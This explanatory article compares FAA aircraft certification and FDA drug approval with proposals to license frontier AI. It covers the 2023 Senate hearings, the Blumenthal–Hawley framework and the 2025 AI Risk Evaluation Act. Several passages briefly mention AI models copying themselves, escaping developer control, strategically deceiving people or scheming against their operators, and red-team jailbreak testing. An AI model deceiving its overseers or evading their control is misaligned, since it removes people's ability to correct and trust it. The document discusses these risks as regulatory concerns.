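# Proposals to license frontier AI in the United States on the model of the FAA or the FDA

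## What is a licence, and how do the FAA and the FDA grant one?

A licence is government permission to do something that is unlawful without it. The government can refuse it, attach conditions to it or take it back. In the United States an aircraft maker needs such permission before it puts a new airliner into production, and a drug company needs it before it sells a new medicine. Since 2023 witnesses at Senate hearings, senators and advocacy groups have proposed something similar for developers of frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. They have often cited the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs, as examples to follow. As of 4 December 2026 Congress had not passed a law requiring such a licence for AI.

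People in this debate use "licensing" to mean at least four arrangements, which differ in who carries the burden of proof and in what happens if the regulator does nothing.

| Arrangement | Who must show what | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The firm notifies an authority and proves nothing about safety | The activity goes ahead |
| Licence for a firm | The firm shows that it is fit to do a certain kind of work | The firm may not start |
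| Approval of a product | The firm shows that this particular product meets the standard | The product stays off the market |
| Stop order | The government shows that a product is dangerous | The product stays on the market |

An understaffed agency will therefore cause opposite harms under different schemes. If products need approval, a backlog keeps good products from the public along with bad ones, but if the agency can only issue stop orders, the same backlog lets them all through. Licensing firms leaves another gap, because a firm that has shown it is competent may launch new products without asking again unless the law also requires approval for each one.

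### Where a gate can stand

A law on AI could require permission at any of four points. The first is the purchase of the thousands of specialised chips on which a developer trains a large model. The second is before the developer starts training, the long computation that fits the model to its data. The third is before the developer's own staff and systems use the trained model. The fourth is before outsiders get access, whether through a paid online service or by downloading the model's weights, the numbers that make it up.

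The earlier in development a regulator requires a licence, the less it can examine. Before training, it can review the developer's plans, security and record, but there is no model to test. At release, it can test the finished model, but by then the developer may have been using it for months, and a thief may already have copied the weights.

Two measuring tools go with these gates. The first is the compute threshold, which sorts models by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. Bills set the threshold at a total such as 10^26 FLOP. A developer can estimate a model's total before training with a common rule of thumb, which is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the threshold. The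 total measures the effort put into training, so two models with the same total can differ in ability. Better methods also let a later developer reach the same ability with less compute.

The other tool is the dangerous-capability evaluation, in which testers check directly whether a model can do a specified harmful thing, such as help someone make a biological weapon. This requires a model to test, so a release gate can use it, but a training gate has to rely on compute.

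### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

The FAA issues separate certificates for an aircraft design, the factory that builds it and each aircraft the factory produces. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes the seven phases of obtaining the design and factory certificates, and the duties of the manufacturer and the agency in each phase.

After the application and a briefing on the proposed aircraft, the FAA and the manufacturer settle the certification basis, the list of rules that the design has to meet. Under the FAA's regulations, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal rules), these are normally the airworthiness rules in force on the date of application, so the requirements don't change while the manufacturer is designing. An application lasts five years for a transport-category aircraft, the class that includes airliners, and three years for most others, unless the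 FAA accepts at the outset that the work will take longer. If the manufacturer doesn't finish in that time, it has to meet later rules.

When an aircraft design has a novel feature that existing rules do not adequately cover, the FAA can still certify it by writing special conditions for that aircraft. It sets those conditions at whatever level it finds necessary to match the safety that its rules already provide for ordinary aircraft.

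Next the manufacturer drafts certification plans. For each regulation, it proposes a test, analysis, inspection or simulation to show compliance, and the FAA evaluates the plan and sets acceptance criteria before the work is done. The burden of proof is on the manufacturer, which must show that it meets every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it has shown this, and certify in writing that it has complied. It runs its own inspections and tests first, then must let the FAA carry out any inspections and flight or ground tests the agency needs. Flight tests for reliability include at least 300 hours of operation if the aircraft has a type of turbine engine not previously used in a certificated aircraft, and at least 150 hours otherwise.

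The FAA issues a type certificate, which approves the design, after making two findings. The design must meet the applicable requirements, or make up for any shortfall with other features that provide equivalent safety, and nothing about the aircraft may make it unsafe for its category. Under the U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* (2019), the FAA "shall issue" the certificate once it has made the required findings, so it has no discretion to refuse. In 2018 Congress told the agency to set up a process that refers overdue milestones to managers on both sides, but a delay does not entitle the applicant to a certificate without the findings.

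A production certificate comes closest to a licence for a firm. The FAA audits the factory, its quality system and its control of suppliers to determine whether the manufacturer can make copies that match the approved design. The registered owner of each aircraft then applies for an airworthiness certificate, which the FAA issues if the aircraft conforms to its type certificate and is in condition for safe operation.

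The FAA's certification service has more than 1,300 engineers, scientists, inspectors, test pilots and other safety staff, but they do not do all of this checking themselves. Federal law lets the agency delegate work to qualified people and organisations, a practice the FAA traces back to the 1920s. Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a manufacturer's own employees perform some FAA functions, and may issue airworthiness certificates. The FAA says it has never let companies certify themselves and that it stays directly involved in testing new and novel features. The obvious weakness is that the person making the finding is paid by the firm that wants it. In September 2022 the FAA adopted a policy that requires ODA holders to investigate every allegation of interference with these employees and report the result. In February 2024 an expert panel that Congress had ordered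 to examine Boeing's safety culture made 53 recommendations, some for Boeing and some for the FAA.

A type certificate normally lasts until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends or revokes it. The FAA can also ground a fleet by ordering operators to stop flying it. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. In the terms of the table above, a grounding is a stop order, because the aircraft already had its certificates and the FAA had to justify halting it.

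Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in January 2012, and the FAA finished about five years later, in March 2017, even though the MAX was a modified version of an older 737 and needed only an amended type certificate. The FAA says an amended certificate typically takes three to five years and a certificate for a new type takes five to nine. Those times include building and flying the aircraft as well as the agency's paperwork. Flying's *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process* reports that the FAA intends to update its standards for transport aircraft so that fewer projects need exemptions and special conditions, which it expects to save money and time.

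### How the FDA approves a drug

Before giving a drug to anyone, a developer must file an Investigational New Drug application with results from animals, manufacturing information, plans for the proposed trials and any earlier data from people. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, reviewers have 30 days to assess it and can impose a clinical hold if, for instance, the trial would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk or the application does not contain enough information about the risks. Holds are rare. According to Ohio State University's guide for researchers, *Drug Development Process*, recruitment can start 30 days after the FDA receives the application, or once the developer has met the agency's requests. The trial can therefore go ahead if the FDA does not object, which makes this first control much lighter than the one on sale.

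Trials in people then run in three phases. Phase 1 gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people over several months, mainly to find out what dose the body tolerates. About 70% of drugs go on to phase 2, which takes up to several hundred patients and lasts from several months to two years. About 33% of those go on to phase 3, which takes 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years, and 25 to 30% of the drugs in phase 3 get past it. The FDA's figures imply that six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials get past phase 3. Since the FDA rarely puts a trial on hold, most of the others presumably drop out because their developers give up on them.

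To sell the drug, the developer must file a marketing application and show "substantial evidence" that it works. Section 505(d) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. The FDA's regulations explain that the controls are meant to separate the drug's effect from spontaneous changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation.

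For decades the FDA normally expected two such trials, and its *Step 3* page still says developers need two. But *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported in February that the agency's leaders had announced a new default of one trial with confirmatory evidence, and that former senior officials objected to how they had developed and announced it. The FDA issued a revised draft guidance in June. Confirmatory evidence can include trials in a related disease, results from other drugs of the same class, or good records of how patients fare without treatment. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) notes that the draft does not change the statute but may shift the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for a second trial.

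The usual statistical test (a one-sided significance level of 0.025) gives a useless drug a 1 in 40 chance of passing a trial by luck. Requiring two independent trials cuts that to 1 in 1,600. How much the second trial matters depends on how likely the drug was to work beforehand. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs work and that a trial detects 90% of them. Then 90 good drugs pass, along with 22 or 23 of the 900 useless ones, so one pass in five is a mistake. If 500 of the 1,000 work, fewer than 3% of passes are mistakes. The FDA therefore warns in its draft that the usual test may be too lenient when a drug that seemed unlikely to work has only a single trial, and it may accept a weaker result where there is strong evidence from elsewhere.

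Congress lets the FDA collect fees from drug companies to pay for reviews, and in return the agency commits to deadlines. The FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* lists the current ones. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA first takes 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to file. It then aims to act on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. A major late addition to the application can add three months. If the FDA misses one of these goals, the drug still cannot go on sale until the agency approves it.

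In practice the FDA stays close to its target review times. Its *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 estimates the median time from receipt to approval at 12.0 months for standard applications and 8.0 months for priority ones. These medians cover only drugs that won approval. Preliminary figures for the previous year's applications put first-round approval at 68% for standard applications and 76% for priority ones. BioPharm International's *FDA Removes Two Study Requirement for New Drug Approval Process* (2026) describes a new voucher programme with one-month reviews for products that officials consider to be in the national interest. A standard review takes about a year, while the trials that supply the evidence take several.

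Phase 3 trials can miss rare side effects because they include only a few thousand patients. The FDA may therefore require further studies as a condition of approval. It also tracks drugs on the market through reports of harm and through Sentinel, its active safety monitoring system. If a drug later proves unsafe, the agency can withdraw approval after giving the company notice and the chance of a hearing. The health secretary can suspend approval immediately if the hazard is imminent.

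### Written standards and trial results

The main difference between the two models is that the FAA checks a design against standards it wrote beforehand, while the FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks. A manufacturer that meets all the FAA's standards has a right to its certificate, and the FAA does not relax its requirements for structural strength because an airliner is badly needed. Nobody has a comparable specification for a safe drug, so the FDA bases its judgment on what happened to the people who took it. It can approve a cancer drug with severe side effects and reject a mild drug that does nothing. An AI law modelled on the FAA would need somebody to write the standards first, and one modelled on the FDA would need a trial that people trust and a way to measure a model's benefits.

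## What did witnesses ask for at the 2023 Senate hearings?

In 2023 the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held three hearings on how Congress should regulate AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired them, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. Three witnesses testified at each. Several asked for licences outright. Some wanted to license developers, others wanted to approve each model, and Microsoft wanted to license data centres as well. Most of them outlined their proposals in only a few sentences, often when answering a senator who had little time left.

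### Altman's licensing agency

The first hearing took place on 16 May, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2023), asked the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. Developers would test their models before release, have outsiders test them too, and publish the results. Experts from a broad range of organisations would help write and update the safety standards. Altman did not name a body to issue the licences. Because he wrote "licensing or registration", Congress could have met his request with registration alone, with no power to refuse.

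*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), published by the news site Tech Policy Press, shows that Altman went further in his spoken testimony. Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, proposed an agency that could issue a licence and take it away, and Altman agreed that it should have that power. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, then asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman first proposed a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can withdraw the licence. He also wanted safety standards based on dangerous-capability evaluations that a model would have to pass before deployment, including a test of whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control. Finally, he wanted experts from outside both the company and the agency to audit whether the model met the stated thresholds.

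Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, asked which models should require a licence. Altman said the easiest threshold would be the amount of compute that goes into a model, though it would have to change as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred to list capabilities and require a licence for any model that had them. When pressed for examples, he named the ability to influence a person's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents.

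The first example shows how hard such a list would be to draft. Any chatbot that changes one reader's mind has influenced a belief, so legislators would need to define how much influence counts and how to measure it. Without that definition, GPT-4 would probably have needed a licence, which Altman did not want. He told Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, that the scheme was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most things), not for models with 2023 capabilities. He also wanted lighter rules for small companies, independent researchers and open-source projects.

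It is less clear at what stage a developer would have needed the licence. The written statement covers both development and release, while the tests that Altman described to Kennedy come before deployment. When Hawley asked about a six-month pause in AI development, Altman said that what mattered was safety standards "that a model needs to pass before training". (The rush transcript prints this reply under Hawley's name.) Altman did not explain how a model could pass a standard before it had been trained. His own example, GPT-4, fits a requirement that applies before release, since OpenAI spent more than six months evaluating it after training.

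### Marcus's review before wide release

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and founder of AI companies, gave Kennedy a different first answer. He wanted a safety review like the FDA's before a company deployed a system widely. The developer would have to make a safety case (an evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough to use) and explain why its benefits outweigh its harms. Scientifically qualified reviewers from outside the company would then decide whether the developer had done enough to get a licence.

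Marcus gave the example of AutoGPT, a program that gave a language model access to the internet and to source code. Outside developers had built it soon after OpenAI released its plug-ins for ChatGPT. Marcus thought an external agency should be able to demand reassurance about cybersecurity before anyone released a product like that.

He based his threshold on the number of users. If a company was going to introduce something to 100 million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". Later in the hearing, he suggested that companies could first deploy to one million or ten million people and find problems while they could still contain them.

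Marcus's proposal resembles the phases of a drug trial but is far looser. Phase 3 trials stop at a few thousand people, while Marcus would apparently have let a chatbot reach ten million before the full review. His threshold also would not cover training or in-house use. It would be hard to apply to developers who publish a model's weights, because they cannot limit how many people run it.

Marcus had signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He told Hawley that he supported it "spiritually, not literally", and that the moratorium he cared about was one on deployment until developers had good safety cases.

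Marcus also asked for a nimble agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them. To explain why he had turned to policy, he described Microsoft's release of Sydney, a chatbot that advised a journalist to get a divorce. Companies had withdrawn two earlier systems, Tay and Galactica, after problems came to light. Marcus would have temporarily withdrawn Sydney too, but Microsoft kept it on the market, and he saw no authority that could overrule the company.

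Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, asked which existing agency could take on the work. Marcus said several could help, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, but that the number of risks and the technical knowledge required probably called for a new cabinet-level organisation. He also wanted an international agency.

### IBM's rules for uses

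Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, an approach IBM called "precision regulation". Congress would define the highest-risk uses and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. For high-risk uses, they would also carry out impact assessments, showing how their systems performed on tests for bias and other effects on the public, and attest that they had done so. Montgomery also wanted companies to appoint a senior official for AI ethics and set up an ethics board, as IBM had. She argued that this approach would reduce the risks without hindering innovation.

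Under IBM's approach, a bank that used a language model to decide on loans would have duties that someone using the same model to write a joke would not. The model's developer would not need permission to build it.

When Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, Montgomery said she did not think so. Existing regulators had said they could act in their own fields, and she did not want to delay action on harms that were already happening. She was more open to licences, saying that some of these tools might "potentially" need one. Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, later asked whether she could imagine a specialised agency working alongside the existing ones. She said "Oh, absolutely," but then recommended only that Congress have the skills and resources to regulate uses and understand new risks.

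Two senators found weak points in Montgomery's plan. Hirono said people can ask the same tool for a joke or for something like election fraud, so she did not see how a regulator could sort models by use. Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, said the existing regulators were short of resources and lacked many of the legal powers they needed. Montgomery agreed, so IBM's plan would have required new money and new laws too.

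Her argument is strongest where a company is already liable for the decision. As she pointed out, an employer that discriminates in hiring is liable whether it relied on a person or an AI tool. The argument is much weaker for someone who asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. That person is not a regulated business and will not file an impact assessment, and the developer may be the only company able to stop them.

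### Amodei, Bengio and Russell

Blumenthal held the second hearing on 25 July, four days after the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. He called those commitments unspecific and unenforceable, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted new and more powerful models to "pass a rigorous battery of safety tests" before their developers could release them to the public. Third parties and the government's national security experts would do some of the testing. This amounts to product approval, whether or not the permission is called a licence. Amodei did not mind whether Congress created a new agency or extended the powers of existing ones, as long as it acted quickly. He wanted restraints in place by 2025 or 2026, and thought the country might need them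 in 2024.

Those dates came from a six-month study of biological weapons that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity specialists. Some steps in making such weapons take knowledge that people cannot find in textbooks or through a search engine. Amodei said the study had found that the AI tools of 2023 could supply part of this knowledge, "incompletely and unreliably". He also said that a straightforward extrapolation suggested a substantial risk that models would supply all of it within two to three years, and his deadline depended on this forecast.

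He acknowledged the main weakness in his own proposal. Testers could not easily find everything bad that a model might do without first deploying it broadly, which created the danger. If nobody could measure the risk, he said, the whole regulatory apparatus would be a rubber stamp. He therefore asked Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, and a national computing resource for AI researchers. He also wanted a way to recall or modify models, since he expected at least one to pass its tests and later prove unsafe.

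Blumenthal asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers, because Anthropic had used leading biosecurity experts for work that another company had apparently given to graduate students. Amodei agreed that testers needed a high level of expertise. He thought it was more important to have a process that regulators could keep changing, because a test that looks reliable one year may later prove unreliable.

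Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of deep learning, asked for "licenses for people and organizations". Licensees would have standard duties to evaluate and reduce potential harm, would have to allow independent audits, and would face restrictions on systems with unacceptable levels of risk. His proposal is closest to the licence for a firm in the previous section's table.

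Bengio wanted the government to define what counts as a dangerous system, update the definition as the technology changed, and ensure that such systems were evaluated very carefully before release. He worried most about published weights. He said that training a large model cost about $100 million, but that anyone could cheaply adapt a published model to a harmful task such as trolling or making deepfakes. A licence for the original developer does not restrain those later users, so the decision to publish is the last point at which a regulator can intervene. He estimated that the right regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely, but he gave that figure in passing, and it is best read as a sign of how much he thought regulation mattered. Because some people would ignore any rules, he also wanted governments to fund research on countermeasures.

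Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported licensing, third-party testing, a national agency and an international body. He pressed hardest for compulsory recall. Companies would have to remove from the market any system that broke certain rules, covering "anything from defaming real individuals to helping terrorists build biological weapons". A system that broke into other computers or copied itself would also trigger a mandatory kill switch. A company could not bring a recalled system back until it had demonstrated that the system would never do the same thing again.

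Russell's proposal combines a stop order with product approval. The regulator must first find a violation, after which the company bears the burden of proof. He wanted to use the threat of bankruptcy to direct money into safety research, because no government agency could match what the industry was spending. He estimated that start-ups pursuing general AI were receiving roughly $10 billion a month in investment, about ten times the National Science Foundation's spending.

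Russell's rule, applied literally, could have been harsher than any of the proposed licences. In May, Marcus had told the subcommittee about a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment. That alone would have justified a recall under Russell's rule, and the developer could hardly have promised, with the technology of 2023, that it would never happen again. Russell expected companies to object that preventing such behaviour was too hard, and told the senators that this was no excuse.

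### Microsoft's licensed data centres

The witnesses at the third hearing, on 12 September, were Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. Tiber Creek Group's *Oversight of AI* (2023), a consultancy's summary, lists accountability, national security, jobs and competition among the topics. By then, Blumenthal and Hawley had published a framework for legislation that included licensing.

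Smith brought a plan that Microsoft had published in May, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. It divides the AI industry into layers and gives each its own rules. Existing agencies would apply existing law to applications, such as a tool that a hospital or bank uses. A new agency would license the most capable models. Developers of these models would notify the agency before large training runs, assess the risks, and have people inside and outside the company test each model before release.

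The third layer is the data centre. Its operator would need its own licence, and developers could deploy the most powerful models only in licensed facilities. The operator would have to show that it had adequate cybersecurity, physical security and safety systems. It would also have to know who its customers were, as banks must.

A data-centre licence gives the regulator a physical place to enforce its decisions. If the agency withdraws a model's licence, it can tell a small number of operators to stop running the model. That works for a model that customers reach over the internet, but not for one whose weights are already on thousands of private machines. Microsoft had a commercial interest in data-centre licensing, since it runs one of the largest cloud businesses and could meet the requirements more easily than a newcomer.

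For AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid, the blueprint adds "safety brakes", which would let people slow a system down or shut it off. Blumenthal had asked in July whether the law should require such brakes as part of testing and auditing, and Amodei said that made a lot of sense to him.

Smith supported licensing for advanced models in high-risk uses. Dally, whose position was closer to IBM's, wanted the rules to follow the risk of each application. He warned that no country or company controls a chokepoint in AI development, so developers abroad could continue regardless of U.S. rules. Hartzog thought that transparency, bias checks and ethical principles were half measures if lawmakers relied on them alone. He asked for bans on some practices and for duties of loyalty, which would stop companies from using AI against the interests of the people who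 trust them.

### Comparisons with reactors, drugs and aircraft

In May the senators who wanted licences talked mostly about nuclear power. Graham said that nobody can build a nuclear plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, said AI systems should be licensed too, with independent testing, and Altman called the comparison "a great analogy". Altman also cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for global rules.

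Russell's nuclear comparison was less encouraging. He said that reactor designers once had to show that they could expect a major core accident no more than once in 10,000 years, and that regulators later raised the requirement to a million years and then to ten million. Engineers could meet those figures because they understood the materials and the designs, but Russell said that this kind of understanding was in its infancy for AI. A licensing body for AI could copy the nuclear regulator's procedure and still lack comparable risk calculations.

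The FDA comparison was Marcus's. Blumenthal was cooler about the agency, and named it in May among the regulators with more failures than successes.

Comparisons to aviation came up mainly in July. Amodei compared future models to cars and airplanes, which are useful but can kill people if someone designs or uses them badly. He later asked the senators to imagine looking at the first aircraft a few years after the invention of flight, when people knew very little about which ones would crash. He wanted a system that would incorporate each new lesson as it came. Russell said predictability was as essential to safe AI as to an autopilot. Blumenthal cited the FAA for its collection of accident and incident reports and asked whether AI companies should have to report their failures too. All three witnesses agreed.

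None of these comparisons addressed the written standards that FAA certification depends on. Amodei was saying that AI developers, like the early aviators in his comparison, had no such standards.

### Which senators wanted an agency?

Graham wanted an agency because it could be "more nimble and smarter than Congress". Welch had also concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology. He pointed out that earlier Congresses had set up commissions when the railroads were mistreating farmers and when Wall Street had no rules. He said that he and Michael Bennet, a Democrat from Colorado, would reintroduce their bill for a digital commission. Booker noted that several federal agencies regulate cars, and thought it unacceptable to do little or nothing about a technology of similar importance.

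Hawley was the most clearly skeptical of a new agency, saying in Hendrix's transcript that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He proposed that Congress instead create a federal right of action, including class actions, so that anyone harmed by AI could sue. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more, and that existing law does not deal well with harms such as large-scale misinformation. Hawley thought the threat of lawsuits would work faster than the lawsuits themselves, and asked how IBM would like to face a $100 billion claim.

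Kennedy worried that Congress would rush into regulating something many of its members did not understand, and told Marcus he was not sure he agreed with an FDA-style review. Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme that would cover such a vast technology, though she did not rule one out.

Blumenthal changed his position between the hearings. In May he warned that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around 'em" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise. By July he had concluded that the country needed some kind of regulatory agency, and he listed a licensing regime for companies engaged in high-risk AI development among the ideas on which he saw bipartisan agreement forming. He still worried about capture, and told the July witnesses that agencies often become captive to the industries they regulate and that private lawsuits are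 a good check on this. That gave him and Hawley the basis for a joint proposal that combined a licensing body to control the companies with a right to sue if that body failed.

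## What would the Blumenthal–Hawley framework have required?

Blumenthal and Hawley published their joint proposal, the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, in early September 2023, a few days before the third hearing. It is a one-page outline in five parts, and licensing is the first. Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by lawyers at Covington, quotes Blumenthal calling it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint for real, enforceable AI protections". He hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of that year. The licensing part is only five sentences long, and Congress could have turned it into a strict regime or a weak one.

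### The licensing clauses

The text from Senator Blumenthal's office covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" and companies that develop models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. Altman wanted to license powerful models, and IBM wanted to regulate risky uses. The senators combined the two approaches, so the framework includes companies whose models are far from the frontier. A specialist company can train a facial-recognition model cheaply and may not know whether a customer will use it to unlock phones or to pick suspects out of a crowd.

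To get a licence, a company would have to give the oversight body information about its models and maintain programmes for managing risks, testing models before deployment, governing data (controlling what it collects and trains on) and reporting adverse incidents. These conditions concern how the company works, so the scheme resembles the FAA's production certificate, but without the FAA's separate approval of each design. A company with four good programmes could apparently release successive models under the same licence.

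The oversight body could audit companies that applied for licences. It would cooperate with other enforcers, and Congress would consider giving state attorneys general the power to enforce the same rules. The body would also report on technical developments and on AI's economic effects, including those on employment. Its staff would face strong conflict-of-interest rules to limit regulatory capture and the "revolving door" through which officials move to jobs in the industry they regulate. In May, Hawley had raised capture as his main objection to a new agency.

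### A gate or a filing duty

The heading of the framework's licensing section refers to a "licensing regime", but the section's first sentence requires companies only to "register with an independent oversight body". The next two sentences refer to licences again. Blumenthal evidently meant a real licence, since in News 12's *Sens. Blumenthal, Hawley work on bill to protect public* (2023) he describes AI companies having to apply for one. The advocacy group Center for AI Policy, in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), also read it as requiring companies to "apply for and receive a license". But if a bill had kept the word "register", a company could have submitted its documents and continued its work without waiting for approval.

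The senators did not define "sophisticated" either. GPT-4 was the best-known frontier model when they wrote, but a threshold fixed at its abilities would cover more developers every year as those abilities became cheaper to reproduce. An agency can study each model if it receives a dozen applications a year, but if it receives thousands, it will mostly check that the forms are complete, and the licence will become registration in practice.

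The Center for AI Policy asked for specific criteria, which the oversight body would adjust as better algorithms made models more capable for the same compute. It also wanted a fast-track exemption for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as those for fraud detection, demand forecasting or autonomous transport. The exemption would leave staff more time for frontier models, although someone would still have to check each claim.

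A more serious gap is that the framework requires a testing programme but does not set a result that a model must achieve. A developer could test a model, find that it gives useful help with a biological weapon, record the finding and still meet the condition.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) commented that Congress would need to define the key elements of safety, responsibility and harm to license firms appropriately. CSET did not oppose licensing, and its executive director had told the House Science Committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new agency to license AI software. CSET offered its work with the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms from AI systems, as a starting point for the definitions. Such a catalogue is useful for recurring harms, but regulators could not use it to set a limit for a disaster that has never happened.

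The Center for AI Policy came closer to a standard. It wanted the licensing body to examine a developer's technical safeguards and information security, as well as the developer's analyses of whether its model could write malware, design biological weapons, replicate autonomously or deceive people strategically. But the list set no level of ability at which a developer should lose its licence.

The framework has equally little detail on refusing a licence. Because a licence is "conditioned on" the four programmes, the body could presumably turn away a company that lacked them, but the framework gives no ground for refusing a company that had all four and a dangerous model. It also includes no procedure for withdrawing a licence or appealing against a refusal. If Congress had enacted these terms unchanged, a company with the four programmes would have had a strong case in court against a refusal.

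The framework also sets no deadline for licensing decisions and no rule for what happens if a decision is late. Congress could have copied the FDA's rule for clinical trials, which go ahead unless the agency objects, or its rule for drug sales, which must wait for approval. Under the trial rule, a backlog would reduce the licence to a filing requirement, because developers could go ahead before the body had reviewed their applications.

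The framework also doesn't make clear when a company would need its licence. The clause applies to "companies developing" models, which suggests a company would need one before training, but the testing condition refers to deployment, which suggests it would need one only before release.

### Lawsuits, exports, disclosure and consumers

The other four parts of the framework do not depend on licensing. Victims could sue AI companies for harms such as breaches of privacy or civil rights, and Congress would clarify that Section 230, the law that shields internet companies from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI. Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries. Developers would disclose essential information about training data, accuracy and safety, and the oversight body would keep a public database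 of models and incidents. Consumers would get notice and a human review when AI makes important decisions about them, and they would have control over their personal data. Generative AI involving children would be strictly limited.

The Center for AI Policy wanted to strengthen the right to sue with strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, for any developer whose model caused more than $100 million in tangible damage. It argued that AI changes so quickly that any detailed standard of care could be obsolete within a few years. A licensing body that wrote down its standards would face the same problem.

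### The 2025 bill

On 29 September 2025, two years after the framework, Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate, with Blumenthal as cosponsor. Instead of creating an independent licensing body, the bill would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* points out that the Department of Energy runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and has long experience of national security research.

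Unlike the framework, the bill sets a compute threshold. It covers any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, which would exclude most facial-recognition models. The secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. The department therefore could not lower the threshold by itself if better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute.

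Covered developers would have to participate in the programme and give the department, on request, whatever it needed to carry the programme out, which could include the system's code, training data, weights and architecture. Companies that own or substantially modify a covered system would have the same duties. The duties would begin when a developer took steps to start a training run, but the developer would not need permission to train.

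Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying with both duties. "Deploy" means making the system available outside the developer's custody, including by publishing its weights, so a company could still use an unreleased model itself.

A company that broke either the duties or the ban would pay at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update says this is enough to hurt even the largest companies. That seems doubtful if the government collects only the minimum, which comes to $365 million a year, or less than 2% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. The bill names no other penalty.

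The department would test how likely "adverse AI incidents" were. These include loss of control, weaponisation by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, which the bill defines as deceiving the people who design or operate the system. Red teams (testers who play the attacker) would use methods at least as strong as the jailbreaks, or tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, they expected in the real world. Outside assessors would also run tests where feasible. Each participating developer would then get a formal report on the risks and safety measures.

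Some of these definitions are very broad. Under the bill, a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming" counts as a loss-of-control scenario, which would include an ordinary chatbot that writes 300 words when its operator has set a limit of 200. The breadth does little harm while the department is only collecting data, but almost any model would fail if a later law used the same definition as a test for approval.

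Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing, and would then update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This order partly answers CSET's point about definitions, because the government would test models before deciding what a licence should require. If the department took its full 90 days to set up the programme, it would have only 270 days to test models and write the first plan. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new funding for the work.

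The bill omits the framework's right to sue, its conflict-of-interest rules for testers and its standing system for reporting incidents. Daniel Ho of Stanford University, quoted in Biometric Update, has said of AI regulation generally that "pre-deployment testing is important, but it is not enough". He wants developers to report adverse events as well, so that the government can learn from what goes wrong after release.

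### Releasing a model that fails its tests

A developer could take part in the programme, get a damning report and release the model anyway. The bill bans deployment only by people who have not met the two duties, and neither duty concerns the test results. The department would recommend ways to contain or reduce the risks it found, but developers would not have to adopt them, and the secretary could not withhold permission. The bill does not expressly require the department to finish testing a model before its release.

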